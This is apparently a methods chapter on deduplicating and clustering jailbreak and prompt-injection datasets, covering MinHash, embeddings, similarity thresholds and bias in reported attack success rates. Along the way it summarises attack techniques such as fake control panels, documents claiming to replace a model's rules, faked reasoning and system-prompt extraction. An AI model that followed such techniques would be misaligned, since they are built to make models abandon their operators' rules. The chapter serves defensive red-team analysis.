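Comparing fragments finds shared wording, so it misses attacks that have the same meaning but different wording. The Beam report lists paraphrases and translations as weaknesses. A translation into a language with another alphabet may share no fragments with the original. Paraphrases are common even in short, curated lists. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) found that 24 of the 500 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, concern the same kind of weapon. If a model refuses all 24 or answers all 24, they distort its score.

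An attacker can also defeat the method by deliberately disguising the text. Changing every seventh character leaves no seven-character fragment intact, so the similarity falls to 0 even though a person can still read the message. More thorough normalisation helps against some of these changes. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which describes a collection of program code, converts text to lower case and removes accents before making the fragments. This normalisation is too aggressive for deciding whether two texts are identical, but reasonable for finding possible copies if the originals are kept.

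Jaccard similarity can also miss a short attack inside a long message. If all 100 fragments of a short text also occur in a text with 1,000, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1. Containment, the share of the shorter text's fragments that also occur in the longer one, is 1 in this case. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, removing duplicates by Jaccard similarity eliminated only 0.2% of the corpus. A later containment test on 2,944 sampled documents found that 180 (6%) were at least half contained in the remaining training text. For attack transcripts, containment helps find an old template that someone has wrapped in new text.

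### Different attacks that look like copies

The opposite error, merging messages that make different requests, is more dangerous for reviewers. The messages mentioned earlier have the same 180-word template and different 20-word payloads at the end. Two of them share 176 of 216 five-word fragments, a similarity of 0.81, so they would be merged at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.95. If the template has 900 words, the similarity rises to 0.96, and two entirely different requests are merged even at the stricter threshold.

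*Fine-T2I* (2026), on a dataset for training image generators, rejects MinHash because the dataset's prompts often have similar wording but differ in important details. The team compared embeddings instead. Embeddings are a less convincing choice for attacks, because an encoder can also give too much weight to a long shared template. Where a program can extract the payloads, comparing them separately is better. Where it can't, the program can list the words in which each hidden copy differs from its representative. A reviewer can read hundreds of these short differences in the time a few full transcripts would take.

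Very short texts also cause false matches. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that removed an attack prompt if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token fragments shared with a single message in a model's training data. The test matched some short harmful requests to harmless ones, presumably because a common phrase made up most of the text. A team can avoid this by requiring an exact match for texts below a certain length.

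Jaccard similarity also ignores how often a fragment occurs, and some attacks work by repetition. A 100-character sentence and a message that repeats it 50 times have a similarity of about 0.93, although they are different attacks. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) audits a dataset of passwords and keys found in program code using a stricter rule, which requires two samples to be similar both in which code elements they contain and in how often each one occurs. Counting occurrences would reduce the similarity of the two messages above to about 0.02.

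### Why this step comes before embeddings

Running hashing and MinHash before computing embeddings reduces the number of texts to embed. Both run quickly on ordinary processors, while every embedding requires running a neural network over the text. Identical texts get identical embeddings, so embedding the copies would add nothing. In the TaskTracker datasets that Damianakis and Psounis merged into their corpus, exact matching left only about one text to embed for every 77 rows. Embeddings can then find some of the paraphrases and translations that hashing and MinHash miss.

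The results are also easier to check. A reviewer who doubts a match can look at the shared fragments, and the exact Jaccard similarity is the same on any computer. Embeddings offer neither advantage, and their results depend on the encoder. When Sha and colleagues applied one similarity threshold with seven encoders, the share of skills flagged as duplicates ranged from 49% to 93%. Fragments also cover the whole transcript, while an encoder may cut off the end.

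Teams that work with attack data already use this order. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), on a filter against jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports removing exact copies with SHA-256 and screening for near-copies with MinHash to prepare a training set of 464,092 records. *DecomposeRL* (2026), on checking factual claims, adds an embedding comparison after MinHash to find paraphrases. With attack transcripts, the embedding step should take one representative from each group of copies and keep a record of how many copies the group contains.

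## What embedding similarity measures in attack text

Embeddings can group two attacks that share no sentences, depending on what the encoder learned to treat as similar. Encoders learn this from examples that mostly concern a text's topic.

### How an encoder learns similarity

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes an open encoder from Google with a typical design. A neural network turns each token of the text into 512 numbers. The encoder averages these lists over the whole text, converts the average into 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1. Some encoders combine the tokens differently. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes using the network's internal state at a marker placed after the last word.

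The training data consist of pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Each text also needs unrelated texts for contrast. Most of these come from the other pairs in the same training batch, and some are "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but aren't. For a text q with partner p and unrelated texts n₁, n₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

L = −log [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) / ( e^(s(q,p)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(s(q,nⱼ)/τ) ) ]

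Here s is the cosine similarity, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that sets how much a difference in similarity matters. The fraction in brackets works like the probability of picking the right partner from the candidates. Suppose τ is 0.05, the partner has a similarity of 0.80 and the only unrelated text has a similarity of 0.60. The fraction is then 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. If the unrelated text had a similarity of 0.78, the fraction would be 0.60 and the loss 0.51, so training would lower that similarity.

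The choice of training pairs therefore determines which texts the model treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs for tasks such as search, translation, classification and sentence similarity. They used about 12 million of the best in a second round of training. In data like these, two texts usually form a pair because one answers, translates or restates the other. Two messages that use the same role-play to request different things would rarely form a pair. If both appeared in the same batch, training would treat them as unrelated and push their embeddings apart.

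### Cosine similarity in two dimensions

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

As a small example, the two-number embeddings a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (4, −3) all have length 5. The dot product of a and b is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The dot product of a and c is 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0, which means they are at right angles.

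Normalising an embedding means dividing it by its length, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). Once all embeddings have length 1, the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, and the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos. Ranking pairs from closest to farthest therefore gives the same order as ranking them from most to least similar, so distance-based methods such as k-means can use the same embeddings.

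### Why unrelated attacks can score high

Embeddings of texts from a narrow domain have a lot in common. Nearly all attack transcripts address an AI model, give it instructions and mention rules or tools. Suppose these common features add (10, 0) to every embedding in the collection. Then a becomes (13, 4) and c becomes (14, −3), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.87, even though the two attacks differ as much as before.

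Training probably does little to teach an encoder to tell attacks apart, because two attacks rarely appear in the same batch of general text. Embeddings from any domain can also concentrate in a narrow cone of directions, a problem that Schechter Vera and colleagues try to correct. A score of 0.8 between two attacks may therefore be ordinary for the collection. A team can check by computing the similarity of a few thousand random pairs.

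Scores from different encoders aren't comparable either, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged. It multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the loss formula by the same factor, which cancels. In the example, similarities of 0.40 and 0.20 give the same loss as 0.80 and 0.60. Two encoders can therefore be equally well trained and rank all pairs identically, even if one gives a pair 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4.

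Schechter Vera and colleagues add two terms to the training loss to make similarity scores more meaningful. One directly penalises misplaced scores for related texts and hard negatives. The other pushes random pairs towards right angles, where similarity is zero, as if the embeddings were random points on a sphere. With 768 numbers per embedding, the similarity between random points is typically within about 0.04 of zero. Without such terms, training does not fix the score that unrelated texts receive.

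Even a single encoder can score the same pair of texts differently depending on its settings. Many encoders have separate modes for search queries and for documents. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* reports that F2LLM, an encoder built on the Qwen3 language model, gave higher similarities when both texts were encoded in document mode. A duplicate cut-off is therefore valid only for the encoder and settings used to set it.

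### Topic against technique

Reviewers often want attacks grouped by technique, but embeddings from general encoders mostly reflect subject matter. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) embedded plain harmful requests about cyberattacks with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general encoder, and ran k-means with 14 clusters, one for each predefined category. Most categories fell mainly into a single cluster. The requests had no templates around them, so they differed mainly in topic. The result shows that a small encoder is enough for grouping by harm topic.

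An embedding can also contain information that has little effect on the clusters. For example, changing an attack's topic might move its embedding by a squared distance of 0.8, while changing its technique moves it by 0.2 in another direction. Two fraud requests with different techniques would then be closer together than a fraud request and a hacking request with the same technique. K-means would tend to group these attacks by topic, even though a classifier using only the second direction could separate the techniques perfectly.

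Embeddings can contain information that clustering does not recover. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) found this in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, using 2,144 newspaper articles that can be grouped by topic or by country. A simple classifier could predict the country from ordinary embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy, but the embeddings did not cluster well by country. The researchers then had a language model read each article followed by a question about its location, and recorded which words the model attended to before answering. Giving those words more weight in the embedding raised the agreement between clusters and countries by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. The classifier's accuracy changed by about a point at most, so the ordinary embeddings already contained the country information.

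A team with a few hundred labelled attacks could therefore train a classifier to identify techniques from ordinary embeddings, even if those embeddings cluster by topic. The reweighting method may work less well on attacks, because attackers rarely name their technique. For four of the five encoders tested, the method's gain was two to six times larger when an article named the country than when it only implied it.

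Luo and Chatziafratis also tested whether encoders follow a question placed in the input. Each test compared a customer's message with one that had the same emotion and one that had the same purpose. Encoders trained without instructions followed the question about half the time, the same as if they had ignored it. Qwen3-Embedding, which was trained to use instructions, followed it nearly always. This suggests that telling a suitable encoder to represent the technique might be an easy remedy for attack data.

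### The PIAtlas experiment

Damianakis and Psounis tested that remedy on 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, with a placeholder in place of each payload. They compared the resulting clusters with PIAtlas, their own classification of 34 techniques in six classes.

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, marked every technique in each template and quoted the words that showed it. Templates with exactly the same set of techniques formed one reference group, which gave 631 groups averaging about seven templates each. The clustering used these labels only to set the number of k-means clusters to 33, the number of techniques that occurred in the templates.

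There were three encoder settings:

- F2LLM-v2-14B without an instruction
- the same encoder with the instruction "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task."
- Qwen3-Embedding-8B without an instruction

Two scores measure how well the clusters match the reference groups. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance, so random clusters score about 0 and identical groupings score 1. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items:

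ARI = (pairs together in both groupings − expected number) / (maximum number − expected number)

The maximum is the average number of pairs that the two groupings place together. Suppose an algorithm sorts six transcripts into two clusters of three. Two transcripts use role-play and four claim authority. The first cluster contains both role-plays and one authority claim, and the second contains the other three authority claims. The clusters place 6 pairs together, the labels place 7 pairs together, and 4 pairs are together in both. With 15 pairs in all, chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32.

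Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. For n items, with nᵢⱼ of them in both cluster i and label group j, and with aᵢ and bⱼ as the sizes of the cluster and the group, the mutual information is

I = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/n) log( n·nᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ) )

AMI = (I − expected I) / (average entropy − expected I)

Entropy is the uncertainty about which group an item belongs to. In the example, the mutual information I is 0.318, the value expected by chance is 0.127 and the average entropy of the two groupings is 0.665, so the AMI is 0.36. Without the correction for chance, the score would be 0.48. The correction matters more with 631 small groups. Damianakis and Psounis consider AMI the more informative score for their data, because ARI is very strict when 33 clusters are compared with 631 groups. Two templates that share three of their four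 techniques still count as different.

The instruction clearly helped on the full set of templates. The last column excludes Agent Security Bench, which combines five wrappers with 400 requests, and shows the average of five k-means runs for each encoder.

| Grouping | ARI | AMI | AMI without Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.055 | 0.261 | 0.30 |
| F2LLM, no instruction | 0.137 | 0.363 | 0.33 |
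| F2LLM, with instruction | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.37 |
| By benchmark, no encoder | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

An AMI of 0.514 is about halfway between chance and a perfect match, but it does not mean that 51% of the templates are in the right cluster. The encoders ranked in the same order with two other clustering methods that assign every template to a cluster. HDBSCAN's clusters matched the labels poorly with all three encoders.

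Much of the improvement depends on one benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Without it, the instruction raises the AMI by only 0.04, from 0.33 to 0.37. The benchmark supplies 2,000 of the templates, and the instruction probably helped the encoder put less weight on their tool names and more on the five wrappers. In a collection without such regular repetition, the gain is likely to be small.

On the full set, grouping the templates by source alone (the bottom row of the table) matches the techniques better than the uninstructed F2LLM clusters do. Benchmarks reuse their own techniques, so clusters that only reproduce the list of sources can still score fairly well. The instructed encoder beats this baseline by 0.11 with Agent Security Bench included and by 0.05 without it.

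Damianakis and Psounis conclude that steering the encoder, not its scale, recovers the techniques. The comparison between the two F2LLM settings supports the claim about steering. The evidence on scale is weaker because Qwen3-Embedding-8B is smaller than F2LLM-v2-14B and also ran without an instruction, although its developers designed it to accept one. The experiment cannot show how Qwen would have done with an instruction, or whether a larger encoder would need one.

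They also attribute the moderate scores to the embeddings, since two labelling runs agreed almost perfectly. But the labels contribute some of the error. When the first author labelled 300 records without seeing the model's labels, most individual techniques matched, but the full sets of techniques were identical for only 56% of the records. That figure may be different for these 4,663 templates, because the sample included extra records from three of the six classes to give every class enough examples, and 126 of the 300 came from the email competition. Still, if the reference groups records only when their sets are identical, even a small disagreement about a record's techniques puts it in a different group.

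### Merging several sources

The experiment's most serious limitation appears when templates come from different benchmarks. Damianakis and Psounis counted how often two templates shared a cluster. The first column below uses ten clusters from a two-dimensional map of the instructed embeddings, and the others use 33 clusters from the full embeddings.

| Pair of templates | Map, instructed | Full, instructed | Full, no instruction |
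|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 97.8% | 47.8% | 19.5% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 39.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Different benchmarks, different techniques | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Random pair | 14.9% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

The instruction made clusters follow technique much more closely within a benchmark but had almost no effect across benchmarks. On the map, templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs. Even templates from different benchmarks with different techniques shared a cluster more often. Each benchmark has its own writing style, and the encoder responded to that style despite the instruction.

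A few large benchmarks probably dominate the 0.3% figure. Agent Security Bench and TaskTracker both contain hundreds of templates that use the same plain techniques, yet these landed in separate clusters. Some smaller groups did mix, such as one cluster on the map that combined PIArena and AgentDojo templates that embed the attack in the user's task and claim authority. The figure therefore shows that mixing can fail almost completely, but it gives little information about any particular pair of small sources.

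In a merged collection, the number of clusters is a poor estimate of the number of techniques. A technique that occurs in five sources may form five clusters, and a reviewer could mistake each for a technique specific to its source. Within a single competition, a technique can be split by scenario in the same way. A table of clusters against sources or scenarios will make the problem easy to see.

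A safer procedure is to cluster each source separately, have someone identify the technique in each cluster, and then combine clusters that share a technique. Another option is to subtract each source's average embedding before clustering, which removes the style its texts share, but also any technique they share. In AgentDojo, 89% of the templates use some form of social engineering, so the subtraction would remove much of what a reviewer wants to find.

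### Comparing descriptions of the technique

A team can ask a language model to describe an attack's technique in a sentence or two, then embed that description instead of the attack itself. The team should tell the model to leave out the topic and use plain, uniform language. This removes the subject matter and most of the source's style before encoding.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method as a baseline for comparing chatbots. A language model described how one chatbot's answers differed from those of others. The researchers embedded these descriptions, sorted them into ten clusters with k-means, and had a model name each cluster from the five descriptions nearest its centre. One cluster correctly identified Grok-4's habit of ending with an offer of further help, which it did 46 percentage points more often than any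 other model tested. This is good evidence that embedded descriptions can capture manner as well as content, but the texts were ordinary answers, not attacks.

Apart from the details it can omit, like any summary, the description method's main drawback is the model calls it requires. In the comparisons of many chatbots, it used 27.5 million tokens, while Jiang and colleagues' proposed alternative used 3.5 million.

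A team that already has a list of techniques can skip clustering when identifying which ones a prompt uses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used embedding clusters only to find out what the attackers wanted and whom they targeted. For techniques, it used a language model trained on logical inference to estimate the probability that a prompt fitted a written description of each one. It accepted a technique when that probability exceeded 0.7, and all the labels were checked by hand. A prompt can receive several labels, which suits attacks that combine techniques, but the method can't discover a technique missing from the list.

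### Sparse autoencoders

Jiang and colleagues' own method gives each number in the embedding a meaning that people can read. It starts from the internal activity of a language model as it processes a text. For each token, this activity is a list of numbers x that is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts x into a much longer list a, in which most numbers are zero, and then reconstructs x from it:

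a = σ(W₁x + b₁)  and  x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training chooses the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction accurate while using few nonzero numbers at once. As a result, each position in the long list tends to respond to one recognisable feature, such as slang or a numbered list. A language model names each feature by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that don't.

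The researchers used an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activity of Llama 3.3 70B. To represent a whole document, they took each feature's highest value over all the tokens. A feature that is strong in one turn therefore keeps its full value however long the transcript is, whereas averaging would dilute it. They then recorded only whether each feature was present and compared documents by the Jaccard similarity of their features.

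This helps with attack review because users can choose which features to compare. Someone interested in technique could keep the features whose names concern role-play, urgency or claims of authority and ignore those about fraud or weapons. In a test on 960 artificial news paragraphs, selecting features this way separated the paragraphs by topic, by sentiment, by time frame and by writing style. Ordinary embeddings produced topic clusters, as did an encoder given instructions.

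The results on 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems were similar. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting. An encoder told to group them by reasoning style produced almost the same three groups. Grouping by the 500 features most related to step-by-step reasoning separated the solutions by how they were written, such as those that proceed by "first" and "then" and those that explain each step with "so" or "since". Instructing the encoder failed here, although it improved the results in the PIAtlas experiment. The two experiments used different encoders, so a team should test whether its own encoder follows instructions.

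However, the new groups were less distinct. The researchers had a language model reassign each solution using only the cluster descriptions. It put 55% to 75% of the solutions back into their original reasoning-style clusters, compared with 94% and 98% for two of the three ordinary clusters. For film descriptions grouped by how they present characters, the figure was below 41% in four of the five clusters. Groups based on manner may naturally have blurrier boundaries, but clusters this loose are of limited use to reviewers.

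For a search query about a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings found a text that discussed loops, while the autoencoder's features found a text that repeated itself. The same distinction applies between an attack that uses role-play and a message that only mentions it.

The method also failed to reproduce the known sentiment and emotion labels of two collections of tweets, as did ordinary embeddings. The researchers explain that if an autoencoder has learned many features for sadness and few for surprise, it may split sadness into several groups before it separates sadness from surprise. An autoencoder with many features for role-play and few for fake system messages could distort attack clusters in the same way.

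This particular autoencoder has two further limits. The service that provided it accepted at most 2,048 tokens, enough for the six-turn dialogue discussed earlier but not for most agent runs. Its developers had also removed many features related to harmful content. Their absence seriously limits grouping by harm topic but probably matters less for grouping by technique, since persuasion and role-play also occur in harmless text.

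## Choosing a similarity threshold

Whatever embeddings a team uses, it has to decide how similar two transcripts must be before it treats them as duplicates. This similarity threshold has no standard value. Four studies of attacks or test questions arrived at values between about 0.5 and 0.9, each with a different encoder, kind of text and purpose.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), an early attempt to collect attack techniques from ordinary chatbot logs, used a similarity threshold of 0.75 to merge tactics. GPT-4 listed 105,438 tactics from about 16,900 attack prompts by chatbot users, and merging those with similar definitions left 5,688. The team compared definitions because tactics with very different names often had the same definition. Dziemian and colleagues looked for something narrower, attacks that work across models and scenarios with only a sentence or a few words changed. They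 linked successful attacks whose similarity exceeded 0.8.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed repeated requests from two safety test sets using a similarity threshold of 0.90. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in a language model's training data. They suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6.

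| Study | Encoder | Texts compared | Purpose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | Nomic Embed | Definitions of tactics | Count distinct tactics | 0.75 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Successful attacks | Find reused templates | Above 0.8 |
| Golchin and Wetter | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Short harmful requests | Keep one request per group | 0.90 |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | Coding tasks | Find test questions in training data | 0.5 to 0.6 |

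Since scores from different encoders aren't comparable, a higher number in this table doesn't mean a stricter standard.

Spiesberger and colleagues derived their range from labelled data. They plotted the share of duplicates against similarity for 128,408 pairs, each with a training text and a test question. Below 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, most steeply from 0.5 to 0.6. Above 0.8 it reached 60% to 85%, so at least 15% of even the most similar pairs were not duplicates.

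This curve can't be transferred to attack transcripts. The pairs were coding tasks, and a language model labelled them. Comparison with a small hand-labelled sample suggests that the model missed real duplicates more often than it labelled other pairs as duplicates, so the true curve is probably somewhat higher. The definition of a duplicate was also suited to checking whether a model had already practised the test. A training task counted if it included the whole test task, but not if it covered only part of it. A reviewer of attacks would need a different definition, which would give a different curve for the same similarities.

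### Duplicates in AdvBench

The number of duplicates found in a collection can depend heavily on the threshold. Golchin and Wetter compared all 520 requests in their copy of AdvBench with one another and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached the threshold. About 89% of the requests were duplicated at a threshold of 0.85, more than 45% at 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99.

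For comparison, only about 6% of problems had a match at 0.85 in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, 16% had a match, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of equal size. The samples must be the same size because each added text gives all the others one more chance of a match.

Mathematics problems are an imperfect baseline because AdvBench requests are short, often begin with the same words and all concern harm, so even requests for different things are more similar. Golchin and Wetter chose their encoder partly to limit this effect. The gap at 0.85 reflects both real repetition and a narrow subject. The figure at 0.99 is much harder to explain without real repetition. A better baseline for a team's own data would be pairs of attacks by different people on unrelated tasks, which share a general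 style but are rarely copies.

The share of duplicated texts is also larger than the share that deduplication removes, because deduplication keeps one text from each group. If every duplicated request had exactly one partner, deduplication would remove only half of them. Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group at a threshold of 0.90, which left 207 of the 520 AdvBench requests and all 200 HarmBench requests.

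### Calibrating on labelled pairs

A team can find a suitable threshold by having people label a few hundred pairs from its own collection. The labellers need a precise question that fits the team's purpose. If the team is cataloguing templates, the question could be whether the second transcript contains a template that the first does not. If it is studying harmful replies, the question could be whether the second reply gives any help that the first does not.

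The team should draw the pairs from separate similarity bands. It would learn almost nothing from random pairs across the whole collection, because 10,000 transcripts form about 50 million pairs and very few are close. In the invented example below, only 65,000 pairs reach 0.80, so a random sample of 400 would probably contain one such pair or none.

The labels give an estimate of the share of pairs in each band that are duplicates. Multiplying that share by the number of pairs in the band gives an estimate of the number of duplicates in it. Precision is the share of pairs above the threshold that are duplicates, and recall is the share of all duplicates that lie above the threshold.

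| Band starts at | Pairs in band | Share that are duplicates | Duplicates in band | Precision with threshold here | Recall with threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 98% | 3,920 | 98% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 6,000 | 80% | 4,800 | 87% | 47% |
| 0.85 | 15,000 | 40% | 6,000 | 59% | 79% |
| 0.80 | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 | 29% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.90, for example, accepts 10,000 pairs. Of these, 3,920 + 4,800 = 8,720 are duplicates, so the precision is 87%. The four bands contain 18,720 duplicates in total, so the recall is 8,720 / 18,720, or 47%. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 raises the recall to 79%, but it also increases the number of wrongly matched pairs from 1,280 to 10,280.

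The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let F be the cost of a false match and M the cost of a missed duplicate. Including a band in which a share p of the pairs are duplicates avoids pM in missed duplicates per pair and adds (1 − p)F in false matches. It is worthwhile if

p > F / (F + M)

If a false match is ten times as harmful as a missed duplicate, the pairs in a similarity band should be merged only when more than 91% of them are duplicates, which puts the threshold at 0.95. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold should be 0.90. If a missed duplicate is three times as harmful as a false match, 25% is enough and the threshold falls to 0.85. At ten times, it falls to 0.80. With the same encoder and labels, any of these four thresholds can therefore be justified, depending on the relative harm of the two errors.

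Labelling only 100 pairs per band leaves a lot of uncertainty, especially in the lowest band, where a small error in the estimated share of duplicates is multiplied by 40,000. If 10 of the 100 pairs are duplicates, the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 16%, and recall at the 0.85 threshold could be between 70% and 90%. Labelling 400 pairs in that band would narrow the recall range to between 74% and 84%. In the highest band, a sample of 100 pairs with no false match is compatible with an error rate of 3%, or 120 false matches among 4,000 pairs.

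The recall figures count only duplicates that score above 0.80. About 49.9 million pairs score lower, and nobody has labelled them. If one in 10,000 of those were a duplicate, there would be about 5,000 more duplicates, and recall at 0.85 would fall from 79% to 62%. The team can check for missed duplicates with little effort by translating or paraphrasing 100 transcripts and counting how many of the new versions reach the threshold when compared with their originals.

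Large families can also dominate the sample. A family of 63 near-identical attacks forms 1,953 pairs, almost half of the top band in the example. Drawing only a few pairs from each family prevents this, but the estimates then describe a typical family rather than a typical pair.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend replacing similarity thresholds with a small model trained to recognise duplicates. They trained a classifier on about 13,400 labelled pairs of competitive programming problems. In a test where a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the classifier had a precision of 97% and a recall of 84%. A team with thousands of labelled attack pairs could do the same, using similarity only to find candidate pairs.

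But precision depends on how common duplicates are. If only 1% of the pairs had been duplicates, the classifier would have had a precision of about 52% at the same error rates. The precision of a similarity threshold also depends on how common duplicates are, so a team should recalibrate the threshold when it moves to a new collection, even if the encoder is unchanged.

### From pairs to groups

Reviewers need groups, but the labelled pairs don't determine how to form them. Suppose A matches B and B matches C, but the similarity between A and C falls below the threshold. Three common rules handle this case differently.

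The first rule, connected components, puts all three in one group because a chain of matches joins them. Complete linkage merges two groups only if every transcript in one matches every transcript in the other, so B can join A or C but not both. Greedy selection goes through the transcripts in a chosen order, keeps each one that matches nothing kept so far as a representative, and hides the rest behind the representative they match. If B comes first, it represents both A and C, but if A comes first, it represents only B, and C stays on the list.

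SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023 to shrink training datasets, also keeps one item from each group of duplicates. It clusters the embeddings with k-means and looks for duplicates only within each cluster. This avoids most comparisons but misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. From each group of duplicates, SemDeDup keeps the item farthest from the centre of its cluster. A team reviewing attacks may want to choose differently, for example by keeping the most severe case.

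For embeddings, a short calculation shows how different the two ends of a chain can be. Let a, b and c be embeddings of length 1, with similarity t between a and b and between b and c. Each of the outer two can be split into a part along b and a part at right angles to it:

a = t·b + √(1 − t²)·u  and  c = t·b + √(1 − t²)·v

Here u and v have length 1 and are at right angles to b. The similarity of the two ends is then

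a · c = t² + (1 − t²)(u · v)

The smallest possible value of u · v is −1, which occurs when a and c differ from b in opposite directions. The similarity of a and c can therefore be as low as t² − (1 − t²) = 2t² − 1, which is 0.28 at a threshold of 0.8. For example, the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) each have a similarity of 0.8 with (1, 0), but their similarity to each other is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

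With three links, the lowest possible similarity is 4t³ − 3t.

| Threshold | Lowest similarity after two links | Lowest similarity after three links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

These are worst cases. If a and c differ from b in unrelated ways, u · v is about 0 and the similarity between a and c is about t². At a threshold of 0.8 that is 0.64, still well below the threshold. In attack data, a chain can form when B combines two techniques, A uses mainly one of them, and C uses mainly the other.

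Complete linkage prevents chaining, since every pair within a group reaches the threshold, but it may split a gradually changing family at an arbitrary point. With greedy selection, two transcripts hidden behind the same representative can be as dissimilar as the ends of a two-link chain. This does little harm in a review queue, because both match the representative, which reviewers will see. The program must compare new transcripts only with the representatives it has kept, because comparing them with hidden transcripts as well would allow chaining again.

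Sometimes the team wants to find chains. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attackers who extract an application's hidden instructions over many questions, often by rewording earlier ones. The detector links each new question only to the most similar earlier one, and only if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A new question can therefore extend a chain but can't merge two existing groups, which makes accidental large groups less likely. The same method could trace how one attacker revised a message over time.

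### Groups in the competition data

Dziemian and colleagues used connected components to look for universal attacks, meaning near-identical messages that work in many settings. They linked successful attacks whose similarity was above 0.8 and kept the five groups that covered at least three scenarios.

| Group | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
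| Simulated environment with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 | 1 |
| Formal document that claims to replace the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 | 1 |
| Rules made prominent by visual formatting | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Invented scheme of ethical modes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 | 1 |
| Harmless opening followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 | 9 |

The largest group has an average similarity of 0.920, which suggests that its attacks are variants of one template rather than a long chain. In the second and third groups, the average is barely above the threshold, so some pairs of attacks probably fall below it and are grouped together only because other attacks link them.

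The last column shows that four people, one for each group, supplied all 98 attacks in the first four groups. The group of 63 therefore shows how widely one person could apply a template, not how many people discovered it. The fifth group is less than a third that size, but nine people contributed to it, so it is better evidence of an idea that attackers share. However, the attacks in this group begin with harmless material, such as a job application, and all-mpnet-base-v2 ignores everything after 384 tokens by default, so some of them may have matched because of their openings.

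### Effects on reported rates

The same repetition affects success rates. Dziemian and colleagues sorted attacks into 27 strategies and ranked them by success rate. The top strategy, which fakes the model's own reasoning, succeeded in 4.3% of about 13,900 attempts, and the second in 4.1% of about 13,500. If about 30 of the top strategy's roughly 600 successes were surplus copies, removing them would eliminate its lead. The largest group in the similarity graph contains about 60 attacks, so the ranking doesn't reliably show which strategy works best.

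Dziemian and colleagues left open how to treat participants who repeat one strategy. The answer depends on what the rate should measure. Suppose ten people use a strategy. One sends 900 variants of a single template, and 90 succeed. Each of the other nine makes 100 distinct attempts, one of which succeeds.

- Counting every attempt gives 99 successes in 1,800, or 5.5%. This describes the traffic that the models received.
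- Averaging the ten people's own success rates gives 1.9%. This describes what a typical attacker achieved.
- Counting the template once, as a success, gives 10 successes in 901, or 1.1%. This describes how often a distinct attack worked at least once.

A report on a competition should give the first figure and at least one of the others. It should also keep the failed variants in the data. When one of two near-identical messages succeeds and the other fails, the difference between them may show what made the attack work.

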